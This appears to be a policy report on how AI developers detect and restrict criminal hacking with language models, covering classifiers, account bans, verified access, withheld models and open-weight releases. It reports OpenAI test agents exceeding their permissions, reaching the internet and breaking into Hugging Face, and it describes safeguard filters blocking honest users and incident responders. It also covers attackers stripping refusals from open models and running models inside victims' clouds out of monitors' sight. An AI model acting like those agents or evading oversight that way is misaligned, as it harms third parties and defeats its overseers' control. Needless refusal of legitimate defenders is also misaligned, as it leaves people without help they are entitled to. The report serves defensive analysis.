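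Classifiers also block honest users. Suppose that one in 1,000 security requests comes from a criminal, and that a classifier blocks 95% of criminal requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 criminal requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so more than nine out of ten blocks would be mistakes. A stricter classifier would catch more criminals but also block more professionals. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked when he asked Claude Code about new configuration options in Git, a common programming tool.

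Even a classifier that misses most harmful requests can be triggered during a long attack. If it had a 1% chance of blocking each request, an attack as long as JADEPUFFER's would almost certainly trigger it. But if it also mistakenly blocked 1% of legitimate requests, a security professional who sent as many requests would be just as likely to trigger it. The developer has to look at the account's other activity to tell the two apart.

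### Monitoring accounts over time

A request that looks harmless alone may look suspicious when viewed with the thousands that came before it. Google saw APT45, a North Korean hacking group, send Gemini thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test exploits, any one of which could have come from a security researcher. Anthropic is developing ways to detect patterns such as an agent carrying out many stages of an attack or deciding by itself where to go next.

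Developers could not identify the dangerous accounts just by counting the hacking techniques each one used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled attackers in its study used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Some low-risk accounts used more than 30.

Monitoring often takes time to work. At the Cairn operator's pace, each day of delay would allow about five more breaches. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for about three weeks. Better detection could have stopped them sooner, but developers cannot judge a pattern of activity until enough of it has occurred.

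Developers can miss patterns even in their own laboratories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that staff noticed in late May that test agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The people responding to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how serious this behaviour was. OpenAI's monitoring did not prompt the investigation that uncovered the agents' attack on Hugging Face until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

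Monitoring also depends on keeping records. A developer that keeps no record of a customer's requests is less likely to recognise an attack spread over several weeks. Anthropic normally requires participants in its verification programme to let it retain their data, but it exempts some organisations.

### Account bans and shared warnings

When a developer closes an account, the attacker has to replace it. If an account costs *A* and lasts for *k* attempts, each with probability *p* of success, it adds *A*/*k* to the cost of each attempt and *A*/(*kp*) to the cost of each successful breach. A $60 account that lasts for 120 attempts adds 50 cents per attempt, or $6 per breach if one attempt in twelve succeeds. If the developer closes it after 12 attempts, it adds $5 per attempt and $60 per breach, which is more than the Cairn operator's estimated token cost. Faster bans can therefore more than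 double the cost of a cheap campaign, unless the attacker has free stolen accounts or can switch to another developer's model.

Google also disables accounts that misuse Gemini. In one case, it disabled the resources behind PROMPTSPY, malicious software for Android phones that used Gemini to work out how to operate the victim's screen. The software's makers had prepared to replace a blocked access key, so the ban alone may not have stopped them for long.

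A developer can ban attackers only from its own service, but it can warn potential victims whichever model the attackers use. Google found that well-known criminals had planned to attack many organisations through a previously unknown flaw in a popular free tool for managing computers. The flaw let someone who already had a password get past the second login check. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe the model was Gemini. It reported the flaw to the tool's maker, and this may have prevented the attacks. If so, the criminals lost whatever they had spent on finding the flaw and building the exploit.

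Most warnings come after somebody has already been attacked. Anthropic shares attackers' methods and technical indicators with governments and other companies, and OpenAI told software makers about the flaws its agents had exploited in their products. Attackers can also make technical indicators out of date. Anthropic's September report describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. Each new detection used to force such a group to spend time rewriting its tools. Anthropic thinks AI can now shift that burden back to defenders, "at least in theory".

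### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail about their activity to match it with techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attack methods. This probably favoured accounts that had done a lot before the ban.

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who was using it, how much the model helped, and the actual or possible harm. They added these three parts instead of multiplying them, so an account could score highly even without a known victim. The score measures how concerned defenders should be and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

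The share of accounts posing medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic became better at recognising serious attackers, their share of its bans would rise even if their number stayed the same.

Detection would have had to improve a lot to explain the whole rise. The ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.50 to 1.28, so if the attackers had not changed, riskier accounts would have had to become about two and a half times as likely to enter the study, compared with low-risk ones. For example, Anthropic might have gone from catching 20% of riskier accounts to 50%, while the share of low-risk accounts it caught stayed the same. This is possible, since the researchers do not report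 how detection changed. The score also draws on Anthropic's classifiers, so an improved classifier could have given the same behaviour a higher score.

Most of the attackers used AI to prepare their attacks. About two-thirds had it write malware, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move through a victim's network. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, though part of the difference may come from the scoring, which gives extra weight to movement through networks. A small share of accounts could still be responsible for a large share of the damage, because one attacker can have many victims. The Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 alone targeted about 30 organisations.

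The study ended before most of the 2026 campaigns. Four-fifths of the accounts had already misused Claude Code, so many more attackers had an agent than used one for an entire attack.

### Verified access for security professionals

Security professionals need to do some things that safeguards prevent, such as testing exploits, so the three developers relax their restrictions for users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

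Anthropic has offered three levels of access since October 2026. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access adds authorised break-ins and is open only to organisations, each with up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications with the American government.

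OpenAI has a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber and a related programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer filters, while Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Increases ‘Trusted Access for Cyber’* describes the activities OpenAI still blocks for verified users.

Google's equivalent, described in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, checks an organisation's security history and ethical record. Flynn (2026) reports in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that more than 650 partners were taking part when Google launched the programme in September.

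| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Organisations, and individuals at the lowest level | Vetted individuals and organisations | Governments and selected organisations |
| Account security | Extra login check, and keys that users replace at least every seven days | For the most permissive models, logins that resist phishing | Logins that resist phishing, and tracking of employees' use |
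| What remains forbidden | Extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, among others | Stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems, among others | Work outside defence or academic research, and sharing or reselling access |

To get this access, an attacker has to obtain a convincing identity or steal a verified user's account. The account rules make a stolen account less useful. For example, a key that expires after seven days could not have supported the three weeks of attacks by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys even for Defense Access.

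Developers can check a person's record more easily than the purpose of each job. Even the extortionist who claimed rewards for reporting flaws could have pointed to genuine security work. Anthropic requires company and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test, but it cannot check with every system's owner.

The checks also slow honest users down. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although Red Team Access decisions have taken longer because of demand. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates, and evidence of recent work. Large firms are more likely to have these documents ready.

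### Holding back the strongest models

A developer can also keep a model from the public altogether. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June it announced that about 150 more organisations would join. In July Google reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners but did not publish how it chose them, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, Axios reported.

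Withholding a model leaves criminals with a weaker one. The blogger jcmunera reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released publicly, scored 73.1% on a test of reproducing software flaws, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview. If an attack needed five successes in a row at those rates, Opus would complete it 21% of the time and Mythos 40%. If each attempt cost the same, a criminal using Opus would pay almost twice as much per breach as one using Mythos. Real attacks are more varied than this test, and many need only a weak password.

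The delay also helps defenders, but only if they use the time. In the earlier example, half of the websites still vulnerable installed a fix each week, so a four-week head start would leave about 600 of 10,000 exposed. An online shop outside these programmes benefits when a partner fixes software that the shop uses, but the partners may not be checking the shop's own code.

Other developers can shorten the delay. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) covered the release of GLM-5.3 by Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Anthropic has also widened access to its own models, and since October has let even individuals with Defense Access use newer versions of Mythos, with some safeguards still in place.

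Governments can withhold models too. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing that users could get past Fable's restrictions on hacking. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the decision, which they believed would weaken American defences.

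The dispute was partly about whether Fable's safeguards had failed. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the requests were defensive, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making Fable worse at fixing bugs. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. But a demonstration can help an attacker who can do the rest.

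### No known hacking with Fable or Mythos

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious hacking with its stronger models, Fable and Mythos. All the hacking cases in its report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The only misuse it reported of the stronger models was a case of distillation, which means training another model on their answers without permission.

Criminals wanted the stronger models, and the one who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model failed, which is some evidence that the safeguards and restricted access work. Anthropic also detected the campaigns in the report, so it can catch serious hacking on its service at least sometimes.

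However, criminals had little time to use Fable. The report covers the nine months from December 2025 to August 2026, and Anthropic did not release Fable 5 publicly until June, shortly before the export controls interrupted its distribution. Before then, only vetted organisations could use Mythos. Suppose Fable accounted for 5% of all Claude use over the nine months, and criminals chose models in the same proportions as other users. Even if Fable's safeguards had no effect, there would be a 60% chance that none of ten operations used it.

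Anthropic also cannot report misuse that it fails to recognise. An attacker might ask Fable for something that looks like ordinary maintenance and carry out the attack with another company's model. If somebody used distillation to copy some of Fable's skill into another model, Anthropic could not see how people used that model. Anthropic's statement is good evidence that Fable and Mythos did not drive the campaigns it caught, but weaker evidence that nobody used them for hacking.

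### The responders whose requests were blocked

Safeguards can also hinder the victim of an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to a test of hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack the company. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, nevertheless asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under American computer crime law.

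Hugging Face's AI monitoring detected the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff first sent the records to commercial frontier models to find out what the agents had done. The records were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

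The responders then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own hardware. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and to help decipher most of the attackers' encrypted code. The team finished in hours work that it said would usually take days. Running the model on the company's own hardware also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

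Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost to the blocked requests. It had the staff and hardware to run a large model, which many victims lack. A company without a usable model would need 47 hours to read 17,000 events by hand at only ten seconds each, which would cost about $2,400 at $50 an hour. More importantly, an intruder still inside could do more damage in that time.

In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos notes that the attack used closed models and the defence used open-weight ones, the reverse of what people had expected. The comparison is not quite fair to public closed models, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced its agents' safeguards for the test.

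Reactions differed over what developers should do. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said responders needed tools that would not refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts. In its own disclosure, the company was more cautious and called the incident "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

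Restrictions can slow some attackers even when an unrestricted model exists, because the substitute may be worse. Sacks overlooks this. Refusals forced the operator of BOSSAI, the Taiwanese hacking system, to use less effective models on limited hardware. A stronger objection than his is that the restrictions also stopped a genuine victim, who needed speed more than most attackers do.

### What the developers changed

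OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models had carried out the intrusion. It explained that it had switched off the classifiers to measure the models' maximum ability, so the intrusion doesn't show that the safeguards on its public models failed. It gave Hugging Face access to its scheme for verified defenders, and in August it launched the two levels of Daybreak. It also tightened the isolation of its test systems and put more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning.

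Anthropic's October changes added incident response and malware analysis to its lowest level of verified access. They also extended the scheme to more customers. Anthropic previously did not offer verified access through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Customers on Google's cloud can now get it, but those on Bedrock still need an additional system that is not yet generally available. Google's Fairwind programme, launched in September, also allows malware analysis for defence, but only for its partners.

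These changes would help a responder like Hugging Face only if it had joined before the attack. The recorded attack lasted about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, including a weekend. An organisation that applied to Anthropic after noticing such an attack could spend two of those days waiting. Anthropic also warns that its filters may still block permitted work by mistake.

Responders with verified access still send evidence outside the victim's systems. Anthropic is developing a way for eligible organisations to store the retained data in cloud systems they control, but responders who don't want to send stolen credentials to an outside company still have a reason to keep an open-weight model ready.

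## Why open-weight models are hard to police

Hugging Face's responders could analyse the attack with GLM-5.2 because no outside company could block their requests. Nor can a company block the requests of an attacker who downloads an open-weight model, and some attackers ran GLM and DeepSeek models in live campaigns during 2026. Bans, classifiers and monitoring work only when the developer controls the service, so they don't affect a copy on somebody else's machine.

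### What a developer gives up

Baptista (2026) points out in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that once a model's weights have spread, its developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. People who run the model privately need no account that the developer could ban, and the developer doesn't see their requests, so it can't spot an attack or warn the victims.

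The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it. When criminals find a way past a hosted model's safeguards, its developer can change the model for every user at once. An open-weight developer can publish a safer version, but everyone who downloaded the old one can keep using it, so a new release can only add to attackers' choices. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", in a warning quoted by The Decoder. According to Forkast, the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes. They fit on one ordinary hard drive, and people can copy them and run them on machines with no internet connection.

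Safety training also gives less protection, because it is part of the parameters that people download. Anyone with enough skill and hardware can train the model further, and some people do this to weaken its refusals. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) lists the freedom to modify a model as an advantage of open weights and the removal of guardrails as a danger. A developer can't allow that freedom without also letting people remove the guardrails. Some models may not need altering. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in its evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

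### A model inside its victims' clouds

An attacker with a downloaded model still needs hardware to run it on. Google suspects that one group, which it tracks as UNC6508, used its victims' hardware. UNC6508 is a suspected Chinese espionage group that has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that the suspected operators installed an open-weight model in cloud systems they had already broken into. Earlier investigations found that the group had kept its access to some research networks for more than a year.

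SiliconANGLE explains that the group ran the model on its victims' computing power, and that its instructions to the model did not pass through the monitoring on commercial AI services. The model's developer would have seen none of this activity, whichever country it was in.

An attacker who runs the model on machines the victim controls leaves evidence there. Responders may be able to recover the instructions and answers, and the victim or its cloud provider might notice a large model running where there was none before. But they will find this evidence only if someone is looking for it, and an organisation that has failed to detect an intruder for a year may well overlook the model too.

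Google's attribution is tentative and the suspected purpose was espionage, but a criminal who has broken into a company's cloud could do the same. In April, a different attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to rent powerful graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, at a victim's expense. If each chip cost $3 an hour, running eight for a month would add about $17,000 to the victim's bill.

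### Removing hacking material before release

A developer that can't control a model after release can still decide what to teach it beforehand. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards success.

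As this training increased, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. The company removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

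Moonshot measured the effect with its own test. The tasks used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with its protections switched on. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and passed a task if it made the program run code the agent had chosen within three attempts. A version trained on the security material passed 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version passed 81%. Kimi K3 had passed 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

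These percentages fit a test of only 21 tasks, with 19, 17 and 7 passes. The 85.7% that Moonshot recorded for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also fits, as 18 passes. A test of 42 or 63 tasks could produce the same figures. But if there were 21, the model passed two fewer tasks without the material, and chance could easily account for that. The rise from 7 passes to 17 between K3 and its successor is too large to be luck.

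The scores also give a rough idea of what the removal does to an attacker's costs. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>.

A score of 81% then implies that *p* is about 43%, compared with 54% for the version trained on the security material and 13% for K3. If every attempt costs the same, removing the material raised the cost of a working exploit, *c*/*p*, by about 28%, but an exploit still costs about 70% less with the released model than with K3. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the exact figures are unreliable, but removing the material clearly undid only a small part of the gain from the extra training.

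The test covers a narrow part of an intrusion, starting with a flaw that somebody has already found and ending when the agent's code runs. It doesn't measure how well a model guesses passwords, moves through a company's network or sorts stolen files. Most criminal campaigns in 2026 depended on such work, and some of it needs only the general coding and planning skills that Moonshot kept.

The result also can't show how long the reduction will last, because someone could try to restore the missing skill by training the model further. That should be harder than weakening a refusal, since the training has to teach the model a new skill rather than get it to use one it already has, but Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure how much harder.

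Outsiders can't easily check what a developer removed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full recipe for its training data. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison as Moonshot, with and without the security material. Buyers and governments could then at least see what each company's precautions had achieved.

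One company's restraint may make no difference to an attacker who can switch models. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash did slightly better on the test than the released Kimi model. If both companies had stopped at K3's level, a working exploit would still cost more than three times what it does now, at the same price per attempt.

### How far behind the closed models they are

Moonshot defends the release partly by saying that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. Independent estimates of the lag depend on the skill measured. In October Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight models* that the lag was six to seven months for hacking. The best open-weight model on its hacking index, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of the previous spring. In December Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far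 Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the general lag was 93 days for K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo, an American open-weight model from Amazon.

*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks (standard tests). Nine were public and eight were private, with questions that outsiders could not see.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
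| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

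Epoch's hacking figure differs from Raschka's partly because Epoch published it before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. The subject also matters, because a model can come close to the frontier in ordinary programming and remain well behind in hacking, especially if its developer has removed security material. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32.2% overall on hacking, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. NIST, the American standards agency, cautions that K3's result is less certain than the others because it came from a single set of 41 exploit-building tasks.

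Public benchmarks can make the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, or train on them by accident. Old benchmarks have a similar effect, because once a model gets nearly everything right, a better one has little room to score higher. On SemiAnalysis's composite of four benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 95.5 and DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, scored 94.1. Harder questions might have separated them further.

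A lag in months also depends on how fast the closed models are improving. On Epoch's general index, the average gap in early 2026 was eight points, or about four months of progress. If closed models began to improve twice as fast, the same eight points would equal only two months, even though attackers' models would be just as far behind in ability. A lag can therefore be short even when the difference in ability is large. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on one index, but trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

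For hacking, the figures from Epoch and AISI are the better guide. AISI also found that the lag, which was between six and ten months through most of 2025, has since narrowed.

### What the delay is worth to defenders

The lag gives defenders a head start in finding and fixing flaws, as withholding a model does. A shorter lag leaves them less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, as AISI warned in the study covered by The Decoder.

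The benefit of a delay depends on how quickly organisations fix their flaws. If an organisation fixes 20% of its remaining flaws each month, 51% will be left after three months and 23% after six and a half. The longer delay would more than halve what an attacker could find. An organisation that fixed only 5% a month would still have 86% of its flaws after three months and 72% after six and a half, so even the longer delay would help it little.

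Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, but sometimes that lag gives no protection. Firefox's source code is public, and its developers may publish a fix in it before users receive the update. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which was at least six months behind the best closed models, had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim would have to click only once. An attacker who used one of the exploits on 1,000 people before they updated would pay about $1 per person. Browser makers could reduce this danger, whichever model the attacker uses, by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

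The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes their warning to mean that governments can no longer keep offensive AI away from malicious users. It argues that open-weight models have made it pointless to debate whether developers should withhold models like Claude Mythos. That goes too far if open-weight models lag six months or more behind those models in hacking, because withholding a model can still keep its extra ability from attackers for that long, though the piece is right that the delay will end.

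### The argument over restricting releases

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that a company running its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off abusers and change the model's behaviour, but loses that control when it releases the weights. He called the path towards ever larger open models dangerous. People who share this view think governments should act before a release, because they can't undo it if they wait for proof of serious harm.

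Supporters of open models argue that restrictions would also take useful tools from people who have done nothing wrong. Moonshot says that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. Defenders can also keep sensitive data on their own machines, as Hugging Face's responders did. Researchers can study an open model's parameters directly and repeat an experiment years later, whereas the developer of a hosted model may have changed or withdrawn it by then.

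Mozilla is concerned about who will own AI. Its report describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who use a phone to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal. In September the best open model was only three points behind the leading closed one on a general index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla compares the situation with the early web, when one company tried to control the browser that everyone used.

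However, the farmers' model fits on a phone and is far less capable at hacking than frontier models. Such examples are a strong argument against banning all open weights but a weak one against limiting the few most capable models. The argument about prices applies more directly to those models, since the strongest open models compete with the most expensive closed ones. Commercial interests also affect the debate. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Moonshot attracts users by publishing its weights. Mozilla has interests on both sides because it supports open models and must protect Firefox from attackers who use them.

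Much of the disagreement about restricting new open-weight models is over what a restriction would change. It can't remove existing models, so it would only deny attackers the improvement between the best model they already have and the next one. Defenders who rely on open models would lose the same improvement, but many of them could apply for verified access to a stronger closed model, which a criminal would find harder. This favours restricting a model that would be a large advance, unless other developers release an equivalent, in which case the restriction would deprive defenders of a tool without hindering attackers.

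### Release rules in several countries

According to Mozilla, the United States debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. An American ban would have done little to stop criminals while Chinese companies continued to publish their models. By Raschka's figures, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 84 days closer to the frontier than Ergo, so attackers could have kept using the better model.

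China's rules matter more, because the main open-weight models in the known campaigns came from Chinese developers. In October the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. Baptista reports that the draft was still open for public comment later that month. The draft names specialised technology, and it is unclear whether it would cover a general model that can also do these things. Moonshot announced its precautions about a week after the proposal, but there is no evidence that the proposal caused them.

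The European Union's AI Act applies to companies anywhere that offer models in the EU. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but not from these. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each parameter in use, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model uses 104 billion parameters at a time. K3 would therefore cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of its size.

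Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. A withdrawal order could stop European companies from offering the model, but it would not delete copies already downloaded.

### Hosting companies, payments and chips

The largest open-weight models are difficult to run in private. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at four bits each, so it takes up 1.4 terabytes. Loading it would take at least 18 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If an attacker rented 24 of them at $3 an hour each, the total would be $72 an hour. A ten-hour attack would then cost $720 if it ran alone, or about $14 each if 50 agents shared the machines. A criminal with only a few targets would do better to buy tokens from a company that hosts the model.

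Hosting companies could therefore check identities, look for attacks and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. TechInformed reports that the Kimi K3 licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, which could include such checks. The licence exempts organisations that use the model only internally, and a criminal would ignore its terms anyway. Attackers can also use a careless host in another country or, as UNC6508 allegedly did, a victim's cloud.

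Checks at hosting companies become less effective as smaller models improve. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that pattern holds for hacking, strict checks would delay private use of a given level of skill by about a year at most.

Payment companies have little part in the download, because the weights are free. They can help identify someone who rents hardware, unless that person uses a stolen card or account. They can do more when the criminal tries to collect the proceeds. If exchanges and banks froze some of that money, the attack would earn less, whichever model the criminal had used.

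Export controls on chips affect developers more than attackers. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that the company had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chip and had trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, Moonshot got around both the chip controls and Anthropic's account checks. The controls may still have slowed Moonshot down, which would explain part of the lag. But they also slow work unrelated to hacking, and they don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

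### Criminal law

America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act prohibit breaking into other people's systems, whichever model the attacker uses. The British law also makes it a crime to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Prosecutors would struggle to apply this to the developer of a general-purpose model with many lawful users, unless they could prove that the developer held that belief. Someone who sells a model altered for criminals would be easier to prosecute.

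BOSSAI, the system that one person in Taiwan used against hundreds of organisations, would have been hard to stop with any of these controls. An American release rule would not have bound a Chinese developer. The operator ran altered models on local hardware, so they needed no hosting company and, once the hardware was in place, no new chips. The police in Taiwan could still arrest the operator, but they would need evidence, and no developer had a record of what the altered models did. Investigators in such cases have to rely on the victims' systems and the attacker's mistakes, such as leaving behind the session logs that exposed the beginner in Addis Ababa.
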